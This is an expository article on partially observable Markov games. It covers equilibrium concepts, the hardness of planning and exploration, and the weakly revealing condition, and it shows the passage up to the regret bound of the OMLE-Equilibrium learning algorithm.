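# Partially observable Markov games: learning equilibria from observations when the state is hidden

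## What is a partially observable Markov game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A partially observable Markov game (POMG) is a mathematical model of several players who act over many steps in a shared environment that none of them can see directly. Each player receives signals about the environment, usually different from those the other players get, and must choose actions based only on these signals. Examples include poker players with hidden hands and robots that work as a team using noisy cameras. Older papers use the name "partially observable stochastic game" for the same model.

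In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced games with a changing, visible state, and Harold Kuhn published a theory of games in which players hold private information. Algorithms for games that combine a changing state with private information came much later. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) presented an exact dynamic-programming method in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* and reported that it was the first.

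### The model

In an ordinary Markov game, the environment is always in one of a set of states, and all players can see which one. At each step, the players choose their actions simultaneously. Each player then receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the actions, and the environment moves at random to a new state. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and the players' joint action, not on earlier states or actions. One run of the game is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon $H$. Each player wants a high total reward over the episode. The players' rewards may be opposed, identical or anything in between.

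When all players can see the state, they don't need to remember the past. Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have an equilibrium in which each player acts based only on the current state, and Fink later extended the result to any number of players with arbitrary rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

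A POMG puts a layer of signals between the state and the players. At each step the environment draws a joint observation $(o_1,\dots,o_n)$, one entry per player, and player $i$ sees only $o_i$. The probabilities sit in a table called the emission matrix, with a row for each possible joint observation and a column for each hidden state. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, set out the model in the form that suits learning theory. Their game consists of a horizon, a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and of observations for each player, transition probabilities, emission matrices, a distribution for the initial state, and a reward function for each player. A step $h$ runs in this order:

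1. The environment is in a hidden state $s_h$.
2. It draws a joint observation from the column of the emission matrix that belongs to $s_h$, and each player sees their own entry.
3. Each player $i$ receives the reward $r_{i,h}(o_{i,h})$.
4. All players choose actions simultaneously, and nobody sees what the others chose.
5. The environment draws the next state $s_{h+1}$ from probabilities that depend on $s_h$ and the joint action.

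The definition varies between papers. Bernstein and colleagues have the signal arrive after the action and make the reward a function $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$ of the hidden state and the joint action, whereas Liu and colleagues make it depend on the player's own observation. The choice of reward convention matters once players have to learn, but policies and equilibria are defined the same way under both.

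### The sensor game and the parity game

Two small emission matrices illustrate different ways a pair of signals can carry information. In the **sensor game**, the state is either left or right, with equal probability. Each player reads the state correctly with probability 0.8, and the players' errors are independent.

| Joint observation | State left | State right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.64 | 0.04 |
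| left, right | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| right, right | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A player who reads "left" should assign probability 0.8 to the left state. Someone who saw both readings would still be uncertain, assigning the left state probability $0.64/(0.64+0.04)\approx 0.94$ if both were "left" and 0.5 if they disagreed.

The **parity game** has two equally likely states, "same" and "different". Each player receives one bit, and the bits agree in "same" and differ in "different".

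| Joint observation | State same | State different |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Player 1 sees a 0 half the time in either state, so the bit doesn't change that player's belief about the state. The same is true for player 2, but the two bits together determine the state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls a game jointly fully observable if the joint observation determines the state, even if no individual observation does.

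The parity game requires the players' bits to be correlated given the state, which some definitions of a POMG rule out. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives each of two players a separate emission table and makes their signals independent given the state. The sensor game fits that definition, but the parity game does not. Every entry in each player's table would be 0.5, so independent draws would produce each of the four pairs of bits with probability 0.25 in both states. Only the correlation between the bits carries information about the state, so the model needs a table for the joint observation.

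### Histories, policies and value

At step $h$, player $i$ has a history $(o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, \dots, o_{i,h})$ of only that player's own observations and actions. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, for each history. The latest observation alone is in general not enough to choose well. Suppose the state in the sensor game stayed fixed for several steps and each player got a fresh reading at every step. After two "left" readings in a row, a player who remembered both would assign probability 0.94 to "left", while a player who remembered only the last one would assign 0.8. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, note that optimal policies may in general depend on the full history.

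Liu and colleagues simplify the later definitions by having a player draw a random seed before the episode starts. The policy is a fixed function of the seed and the history, so each seed gives a deterministic policy, which is a complete plan that names one action for every history that could arise. A random policy is therefore a lottery over complete plans. This is no more restrictive than randomising separately at every step. Bernstein and colleagues point out that players in these games never forget what they have seen, and Kuhn's theorem of 1953 shows that, for such players, any step-by-step randomisation is equivalent to a lottery over plans.

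Policies are independent if each player has a private seed unrelated to the others', and correlated if the players share a seed. A shared seed lets players coordinate their plans, but it carries no information about the hidden state because the players draw it before play begins.

The value $V_i(\pi)$ of a joint policy $\pi$ for player $i$ is the total reward that player can expect over an episode when everybody follows $\pi$. Garrido-Merchán works out values for a one-step problem that has exactly the signals of the sensor game. A victim is behind the left or the right door, and two rescuers each get one reading and must each enter a door. If both enter the correct door they score 10, if both enter the wrong one they score −10, and if they split up they score a penalty $p$. Each rescuer has four deterministic policies, which are to go left always, to go right always, to follow the reading,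 or to do the opposite of the reading. When both follow their readings the value is

$$0.64\cdot 10 - 0.04\cdot 10 + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p .$$

With $p=-2$ this comes to 5.36, the best any pair of policies can do. With $p=-20$ it comes to −0.4, so the rescuers would do better to ignore their sensors and always both go left, which has value 0. The sensors are equally good in both cases, but the penalty for failing to coordinate is larger in the second.

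### Equilibria

For a single player, solving the game means finding a policy of highest value. With several players whose rewards differ there is no such thing as the best policy, because the value of anything one player does depends on the others. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Learning algorithms only ever get close, so the working notion is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which

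$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi) + \epsilon \quad\text{for every player } i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the exact equilibrium.

When $p=-2$ and both rescuers always go left, one of them can raise the value from 0 to 2 by following the sensor instead. No other switch by a single rescuer raises it as much, so this pair of policies is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium for $\epsilon=2$ but not for any smaller $\epsilon$. When $p=-20$, it is an exact equilibrium for both rescuers to follow their sensors, because a rescuer who abandons the sensor alone mostly causes more splits, each with a penalty of 20. This equilibrium has value −0.4, while "both always go left" is also an exact equilibrium and has value 0. A game can therefore have several equilibria with different values even when the players want exactly the same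 thing, so finding an equilibrium does not guarantee finding a good one.

At least one equilibrium always exists if the horizon and the sets of actions and observations are finite. Each player then has finitely many deterministic policies, so a two-player game can be written as a table with player 1's policies as rows, player 2's as columns, and both players' values in each cell. With more players, the table has more dimensions. This turns the whole multi-step game, hidden states included, into a matrix game with a single move. Bernstein and colleagues note that every finite-horizon game of this type has such a form, and Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy over the rows is a policy for player 1 with a private random seed.

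In Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists, each player starts with any mixed strategy and shifts some probability towards the pure strategies that would earn more than the current mixture. This adjustment is a continuous map from the space of mixed strategies to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. No player can have a better pure strategy at that point. If one did, the adjustment would reduce the probability of some strategy the player already uses, because at least one of those earns no more than the average. The fixed point is therefore an equilibrium. The proof needs mixed strategies because some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whichever player is losing always wants to turn their coin over, and the only equilibrium is for both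 to choose at random.

The proof doesn't show how to find the equilibrium, and the table quickly becomes enormous as the number of steps grows. In an example from *State Uncertainty*, a chapter of Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, two caregivers look after a baby who may or may not be hungry. Each caregiver has three actions and two possible observations. Over $d$ steps, with the first action taken before any observation, a caregiver has $|A|^{(|O|^d-1)/(|O|-1)}$ plans, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. Two steps give each caregiver 27 plans, so the table has 729 cells, and five steps give each about $6\times 10^{14}$ plans.

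Two weaker solution concepts let the players use a shared random seed. It is as if a mediator drew a joint plan from a distribution that everybody knows and privately told each player their own part.

- In a **correlated equilibrium** no player gains by replacing the recommended plan with another, even after hearing the recommendation and reasoning about what it implies for the others.
- In a **coarse correlated equilibrium** a player has to decide beforehand whether to deviate, without hearing the recommendation, and no such deviation pays.

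Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so all three exist whenever the first does.

Garrido-Merchán gives one-step examples in which the concepts lead to different outcomes. In the game of chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 6 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither does, both get 0. The best Nash equilibrium has an expected combined payoff of 9.33. A mediator can raise this to 10.5 by recommending "both swerve" half the time and each of the two outcomes where only one swerves a quarter of the time. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either action, so has no reason to disobey.

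Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three moves with equal probability and recommends it to both players. If both follow the recommendation, they tie and earn 0. A player who decides in advance to ignore the mediator also earns 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" knows that the opponent was also told "rock" and can win by playing paper. In a POMG, the mediator recommends a complete plan for every history, and the same distinction applies to plans.

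### Regret and sample complexity

So far, the transition probabilities and emission matrices could have been common knowledge. A learner starts without them and has to gather data by playing repeated episodes. In self-play, the algorithm controls all the players and can use every player's observations and actions from the whole trajectory, but never the hidden states. The sample complexity of a method is the number of episodes it needs to return an $\epsilon$-equilibrium with a stated probability.

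Regret measures the shortfall along the way. If the players use the independent policies $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, their Nash regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi^k_{-i})-V_i(\pi^k)\Big).$$

Each term is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which that episode's policies form an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. Rescuers who keep playing "always left" when $p=-2$ add 2 to their regret in every episode, so it reaches 200 after a hundred episodes. If a learner's policies approach equilibrium, its regret grows more slowly than $K$. Regret for the two correlated equilibria is defined in the same way, except that the inner maximum is taken over the appropriate set of deviations. When the algorithm controls only one player, regret must be measured against another benchmark, such as the reward that player could guarantee against any opposition.

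A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity. Liu and colleagues prove that, in games whose observations are informative enough, regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. A policy picked at random from the $K$ played has a shortfall of at most twice the average, with probability at least one half. The number of episodes needed to reach a shortfall of $\epsilon$ is therefore proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many episodes.

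### Special cases, and what players see in common

Several well-known models are special cases of POMGs. With one player, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and an equilibrium is an optimal policy. If all players share one reward function, as the rescuers do, the game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. A best joint policy then exists and is always a Nash equilibrium, since a deviation that helped one player would help them all. However, the rescuers with $p=-20$ show that a Nash equilibrium need not be a best joint policy. If every player's observation is the state itself, the POMG is a Markov game.

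Poker is an extensive-form game with imperfect information. The states of such a game form a tree, so only one sequence of events leads to each state, and a player's current observation contains everything that player has seen and done before. Liu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any such game is also a POMG of comparable size. A POMG can also be converted into a tree by making every possible history a node, but the result can be much larger. They construct a one-player example with two states, two actions and two observations whose tree version needs at least $4^{H-1}$ distinct observations for $H$ steps, which is 262,144 for ten steps.

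Finally, some observations are private, like a player's own hand in poker, and others are public, like the face-up cards on the table. The standard definition of a POMG gives each player a single observation without marking which part of it the others also receive. For this reason, *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits the observation into a private and a public part. For information to be public, the players must all know it and be able to count on each other knowing it. In the paper's example, a traveller knows that a friend would gladly come to the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would welcome it, but they have never talked about it, so the traveller should probably take a taxi. Each player can rule out every situation that conflicts with the public information and count on the others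 to do the same, which often lets an algorithm break a large game into smaller ones. Merging the two parts again leaves each player's knowledge, choices and outcomes unchanged, but anyone who wants to use the public part must first identify it.

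## Why is this harder than a hidden state alone or several players alone?

A hidden state forces a player to remember the past, and it may force a learner to search for a good policy without guidance. When there are other players, each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A POMG has both problems, and combining them adds a third. Players must form beliefs about what the others have seen, and those beliefs depend on everybody's policies.

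### Memory

Because the latest observation alone is not enough to choose well, a policy needs an action for every history. Suppose a player has two possible observations and two actions, and the game lasts three steps. There are 2 possible observation sequences at the first step, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, which makes 14. A deterministic plan picks one of two actions for each of them, so the player has $2^{14}=16{,}384$ plans. Past actions don't add to the count, because the plan and the observations already determine them. In general the number of plans is

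$$|A|^{\,|O|+|O|^2+\dots+|O|^H}.$$

The exponent is $|O|$ times larger than in the caregivers' game, because here an observation comes before the first action.

A player who looked only at the step number and the latest observation would have $2^6=64$ plans. With full memory and ten steps instead of three, a player has $2^{2046}$ plans, a number with 616 digits. Liu and colleagues call this growth doubly exponential because the horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

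A single player has a way to compress the history. The player keeps a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each hidden state, and after action $a$ and observation $o$ updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \mathbb{O}(o\mid s')\sum_{s}\mathbb{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

With one player and two hidden states, the belief (the probability of each state given the history) is a single number however long the history is. Two histories at the same step that lead to the same belief call for the same action, so the player can treat the belief as a visible state. The number of possible beliefs may still grow exponentially with the horizon. With several players, this compression is generally unavailable, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out, because each player has different information.

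### Beliefs about the other players

If the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a POMDP whose hidden state also includes the other players' histories, because these determine what they will do next. In the sensor game, a player who reads "left" should assign probability $0.8\cdot 0.8+0.2\cdot 0.2=0.68$ to the other player having read "left" too. After $h$ steps, the player must consider up to $|O|^h$ observation sequences for each of the others.

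The policies are not fixed while the players are looking for an equilibrium, and this undermines backward induction, the standard method for games with a visible state. Backward induction starts at the last step and computes what each player can expect to earn from every state. These values then serve as the rewards for the step before, and so on back to the start.

A very small version of poker shows what goes wrong. Player 1 gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and player 2 doesn't see it. Player 1 then either folds and loses 1, or bets. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses 1, or calls. If player 2 calls, they lose 2 if the card is high and win 2 if it is low. Each player wins what the other loses.

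If player 2 could see the card, backward induction would work. Player 2 would call against a low card and fold against a high one, so player 1 would bet only with a high card. With the card hidden, suppose that player 1 always bets on a high card and bluffs on a low one with probability $q$. After a bet, player 2 should believe that the card is high with probability

$$\Pr(\text{high}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

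Calling is better than folding if this is below 3/4, that is, if $q$ is above 1/3. Player 2 therefore can't solve the last step without knowing $q$, but $q$ is part of player 1's policy at the earlier step, which backward induction hasn't reached yet.

Guessing the right belief isn't enough either. In equilibrium player 1 bluffs with probability 1/3, so player 2's belief is exactly 3/4, and calling and folding are equally good at the last step. But if player 2 always called, player 1 would stop bluffing, since a bluff would lose 2 and folding loses only 1. Player 2 has to call with probability 2/3, which makes a bluff worth $\tfrac13\cdot 1-\tfrac23\cdot 2=-1$, the same as folding, so the two steps have to be solved together.

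Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, call this dependence of beliefs on past strategies "the essential impediment" to backward induction. They also identify games without it, such as those where all players learn each other's observations and actions one step late. In these games, the beliefs they hold in common don't depend on anyone's policy, so backward induction works.

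### Exploration

The difficulties described so far arise even when the players know the rules. A learner who doesn't know the rules also has to find out which actions lead to reward, and this can take exponentially many episodes even with one player.

The standard example is a combination lock. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) builds one with a good and a bad state at each of $H$ steps. One action per step is correct and keeps the player in the good state. Any other action leads to the bad state, where the player stays until the episode ends. Both states produce the same observation. A player who takes the correct action at every step receives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\epsilon$, and anyone else receives it with probability $1/2$.

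The learner gets no useful signal until the end of the episode, and the reward is informative only about the sequence just tried, so the problem is the same as finding the best of $|A|^H$ slot machines. Telling a coin with bias $\epsilon$ from a fair one takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ tosses, and the learner may have to repeat such a test for every sequence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $|A|^H/(72\,\epsilon^2)$ episodes, any algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of failing on some lock of this kind. For two actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 1.5 million episodes, and adding ten steps multiplies the number by 1,024.

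The lock can be hard even when the observations change. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) show this in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* with a lock that has two good states, two bad states and two observations. Until the last step, each observation is shared by one good state and one bad state, so it doesn't reveal whether the state is good or bad. Every sequence of these observations is equally likely whatever the player does, so the learner still needs on the order of $|A|^{H-1}$ episodes. Adding more observations doesn't help by itself. Jin and colleagues split one of the two into four, which gives five observations for four states, and the lock is just as hard. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses modified locks to prove a lower bound on regret.

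If the player could see whether the state was good, the lock would be easy. Ten actions and six dials give a million combinations, but a player who can tell when a dial is wrong can fix the dials one at a time in at most 60 episodes. A lock with visible states typically needs about $|A|^H$ states to be as hard as the hidden lock, according to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021), while the hidden lock needs a number proportional to $H$.

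Too many distinct observations can have the same effect as useless ones. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs locks in which each observation belongs to only one state, but there are so many observations that the learner almost always sees new ones and can't tell which state they indicate. The paper proves that a learner given only a class of candidate policies can need exponentially many samples, even with a simulator that returns the outcome of any action in any situation.

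With several players, the difficulty also depends on whose observations the learner can use. Suppose two players face a lock and each receives a random bit at every step. As in the parity game, the bits agree in the good state and differ in the bad one. In self-play, the algorithm can compare the two records and open the lock one dial at a time. An algorithm that sees only one player's record can't do this. Liu and colleagues prove that learning against an outside opponent is hard for a similar reason.

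### How much computation planning takes

Even when the complete rules are known, finding a good policy can take too much computation. Complexity theorists study this by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether some policy reaches a given value. They call a problem "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. The results below for games with several steps assume a horizon no longer than the game's description.

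| Problem, with the rules known | Complete for | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One player, visible state | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| One player, hidden state | PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time |
| A team of two or more, hidden state | NEXP | Problems where a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time |
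| Two opposing teams of at least two, hidden state | NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$ | The same, but the computer also gets free answers to questions in NP, the class where checking a guess takes polynomial time |
| Nash equilibrium of a two-player, one-move game | PPAD | Search problems whose solution must exist because it lies at the end of a path, which may be exponentially long |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved the two results for a single player. A computer can solve a POMDP with limited memory because it can go through the tree of histories one branch at a time. It works out the best action at the end of a branch, passes the value back and reuses the memory for the next branch.

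With two players, the computer can no longer treat branches separately. Player 1 must take the same action on all branches where player 1 has made the same observations, whatever player 2 has observed. A change that helps on one branch may hurt on another, so the obvious method is to write down a complete joint policy, which is exponentially long, and then check it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the problem is NEXP-complete for any team of at least two, so this method is essentially unavoidable in the worst case.

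The proof turns a NEXP-complete puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to cover a huge square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit together. In a simpler construction, from an earlier version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals the position of one to each player, bit by bit. Each player then names a tile. The team gets −1 if the answers break a rule, for example if both players have the same square but name different tiles, and 0 otherwise. Neither player knows where the other's square is, so the team can be sure of 0 only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. A board of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million squares, but the bits take only 40 steps to reveal. The game stays small because the hidden state records how the two squares are related rather than where they are.

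Allen (2015) notes in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that a player who saw both squares could cheat by making up two tiles that fit. The hardness therefore comes from the players having different information. In the 2002 version, Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem stays NEXP-complete for two players even if their joint observation always determines the state. So the players may still face a very hard planning problem even when their observations would be ideal for an algorithm that pools them.

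The step from PSPACE to NEXP also makes the hardness more certain. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to need more than polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then NEXP-complete problems cannot be solved even in exponential time.

Competition between teams makes the problem harder still. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity* (2008), ask whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward no matter what the other team does. A computer can guess the first team's policies, but it must then check that the second team has no good reply. Their proof needs at least two players per team, and they left open the case of one player against one. Allen gets the same complexity for teams of any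 size, but uses a different definition of winning, which requires the first team to do well only when its opponents also do well.

Finding an equilibrium between two individual opponents in a zero-sum game takes at most exponential time if they can randomise. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that a computer can solve such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and the tree of a POMG is at most exponentially large.

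The NEXP result is about the best policy for a team, and a team can be in equilibrium without playing that policy. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a POMG is still hard, for two other reasons. A POMDP is a POMG with one player, so the problem is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A one-move game is also a POMG, and Chen and Deng proved in 2006, building on work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players and no hidden state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* puts games with many steps and a visible state in the same class. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of a one-move game are much easier to find, because a linear program can compute them in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

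### Data, computation and the worst case

The lock is statistically hard, meaning that a learner needs too much data. It takes almost no computation, since anyone who has the rules can read off the combination. The tiling game is computationally hard, because the players still have to find the tiling even though they know all the rules and more data would not help.

An algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes may still take too long to run. Jin and colleagues' method learns a near-optimal policy from that many episodes in POMDPs with sufficiently informative observations. But before each round of data collection, it must find the best policy across all the models that still fit the data, and no polynomial-time procedure for this is known. Liu and colleagues' method for POMGs has the same limitation.

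These hardness results are worst-case: they show that every algorithm fails on some game, but that game may be nothing like the ones people want to solve. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that planning drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if a team's joint observation determines the state and each player's actions affect only that player's own part of the environment and own observations. If the team also has a single goal state and every action has the same cost, planning drops to P-complete. Adding goal states without the independence doesn't lower the complexity.

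Restrictions can reduce both the data and the computation that learning requires. Jin and colleagues show that a learner needs only polynomially many episodes and polynomial time if a POMDP has deterministic transitions, a fixed initial state, and clearly different observation probabilities for any two states. For games with several players, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, aim for quasi-polynomial time. They need informative observations as well as shared information, because the problem remains hard with sharing alone.

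The amount of data needed also depends on how informative the observations are. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) studies a lock that, at each step, has a small probability $\alpha$ of revealing whether the state is good and otherwise shows a blank. If $\alpha=0.001$ and the lock has $H=10$ steps, a learner who plays 50 episodes sees 450 signals before the final steps, and there is a 64% chance that all of them are blank. Unless the lock is short enough to try every combination, the learner needs on the order of $1/(\alpha H)$ episodes just to have a good chance of seeing one useful signal.

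## When do observations carry enough information to learn an equilibrium?

The hidden lock takes exponentially many episodes to open because its good and bad states produce the same observations. Liu and colleagues exclude such games by requiring the joint observations to carry a minimum amount of information about the state. An algorithm that controls all the players can then learn an approximate equilibrium in a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the game.

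### The weakly revealing condition

Observations have to distinguish mixtures of states, not just individual states. Suppose a game has three states and all players see the same signal. State A always shows "left", state B always shows "right", and state C shows each half the time. Any two of these states are easy to tell apart after a few signals. But a game that is in A or B with equal probability shows "left" half the time, exactly like a game in C. If A and B lead to different states than C does, the learner needs to distinguish these two cases but can't do so from the current signal.

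Multiplying the emission matrix $\mathbb{O}$ by a mixture $\nu$ gives the probabilities of the joint observations under that mixture. Two mixtures look identical if their difference $x=\nu_1-\nu_2$ satisfies $\mathbb{O}x=0$. If $\mathbb{O}x$ is tiny but not zero, the mixtures look different in principle, but the learner needs a lot of data to notice. Singular values measure how much a matrix shrinks or stretches vectors. A matrix turns the sphere of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. With $S$ states and at least as many joint observations, the $S$-th singular value is the shortest of these:

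$$\sigma_S(\mathbb{O})=\min_{x\neq 0}\frac{\lVert \mathbb{O}x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

Liu and colleagues call a game $\alpha$-weakly revealing if $\sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h)\ge\alpha>0$ at every step $h$. Here "weakly" means that a single observation need not reveal the state.

In the sensor game, the difference between the two states is $x=(1,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$. Subtracting the columns of the emission matrix gives $\mathbb{O}x=(0.6,\,0,\,0,\,-0.6)$, which has length $0.6\sqrt2$, so the matrix multiplies the length of $x$ by 0.6. No other vector shrinks more. In the parity game, $\mathbb{O}x=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5)$ has length 1, so the factor is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. One player's table in the parity game has 0.5 in every cell, so subtracting its columns gives zero.

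| Emission matrix | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|
| Visible state | 1 |
| Parity game, joint observation | 0.71 |
| Sensor game, joint observation | 0.6 |
| Sensor game, one player's observation | 0.6 |
| Parity game, one player's observation | 0 |
| Hidden lock | 0 |

The value is still 0.6 with the second sensor. Someone who sees both readings can be more confident when the readings agree but has to guess when they disagree, so the probability of naming the right state is 0.8, the same as with one sensor.

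The value of $\alpha$ also depends on how widely each state spreads its observations. In the parity game the joint observation determines the state, yet $\alpha$ is below 1 because each state is equally likely to produce either of two pairs of bits. If each state produced one of 10,000 equally likely images, and no two states shared an image, $\alpha$ would be 0.01. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* shows that if each observation can come from only one state, $\alpha$ is at least $1/\sqrt O$, where $O$ is the number of observations.

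The condition also explains why extra observations did not make the four-state lock easier. Each good state still had the same column as a bad state, so the smallest singular value stayed at zero no matter how many rows the matrix had.

### Information for the learner and information for the players

The condition applies to the joint observation, even though there might be no player who ever sees it. In the parity game, neither player can learn anything about the state during play, but the game satisfies the condition with $\alpha\approx0.71$. In self-play, the algorithm can use all players' records to estimate how the states change and what observations they produce, even though each player's computed policy relies only on that player's own history.

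Liu and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than requiring each player's own observations to be informative. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (Altabaa and Yang, 2024) draws the same distinction in a more general model, which specifies separately what an agent knows when it acts and what the learning algorithm can observe.

A game can therefore be easy to learn even when its players observe almost nothing about the state. If a parity game gives players no private information about the state, their equilibrium policies can't react to it. The algorithm finds policies from which no player gains by deviating, given what each player can see, but these policies may earn far less reward than players who could see the state would get.

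### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues' method is OMLE-Equilibrium, where OMLE stands for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner knows the reward functions, the numbers of states, actions and observations, and a value of $\alpha$ that the true game satisfies. A model $\theta$ is a complete guess at everything else: the transition probabilities, the emission matrices and the distribution of the initial state. The algorithm runs as follows:

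1. Start with the set $\mathcal B$ of all models whose emission matrices satisfy the condition for the given $\alpha$.
2. For each player $i$ and each deterministic joint policy $\mu$, find the highest value that any model in $\mathcal B$ gives that player, $\bar V_i(\mu)=\sup_{\theta\in\mathcal B}V_i(\mu;\theta)$.
3. Enter these values in a table with one cell for each deterministic joint policy, and compute an equilibrium $\pi^k$ of this matrix game.
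4. Play one episode with $\pi^k$ and record all joint observations and actions.
5. Rebuild $\mathcal B$ from the models in the starting set that explain all the records so far almost as well as the best model does. Go back to step 2.

After $K$ episodes, the algorithm returns one of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ at random. It learns a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, depending on which kind Step 3 computes.

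Step 5 measures fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded data. A model stays in $\mathcal B$ if its log-likelihood is within a margin $\beta$ of the highest. The players' random choices have the same probabilities under every model, so they cancel when models are compared.

Suppose the only unknown in the sensor game is the accuracy $p$ of the two sensors. The readings agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p=0.8$. If they agree in 68 of 100 one-step episodes, an accuracy of 0.8 fits best. The log-likelihood is about 2.1 lower for $p=0.7$ and 5.7 lower for $p=0.9$, so a margin of $\beta=3$ keeps 0.7 and removes 0.9. After 1,000 episodes with the same rate of agreement, the gaps are ten times as large, and the same margin removes both. An accuracy of 0.2 fits exactly as well as 0.8 because it only swaps the names of the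 two states. The algorithm doesn't need to choose between them, since both predict the same observations.

With only the best-fitting model, the learner would almost always have the wrong one, because some other model will match the random noise in the data slightly better than the truth does. The margin has to be large enough to keep the true model in $\mathcal B$. Liu and colleagues set it to

$$\beta=c\,\big(H(S^2A+SO)\log(SAOHK)+\log(K/\delta)\big),$$

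where $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The term $H(S^2A+SO)$ is roughly the number of unknown probabilities in the model. A game with more unknowns needs a wider margin because there are more ways to fit noise.

Step 2 is optimistic so that the players explore. If a plan leads to a part of the game that nobody has visited, the remaining models make different predictions about what happens there, and at least one of them probably predicts a high reward. This makes the plan attractive in the matrix game. When the players try it, either they get the high reward or the new data are evidence against the models that predicted it.

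### The guarantee and why it holds

The main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after every number of episodes $k\le K$ satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(k)\le C\cdot\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\cdot\sqrt{d\,k},$$

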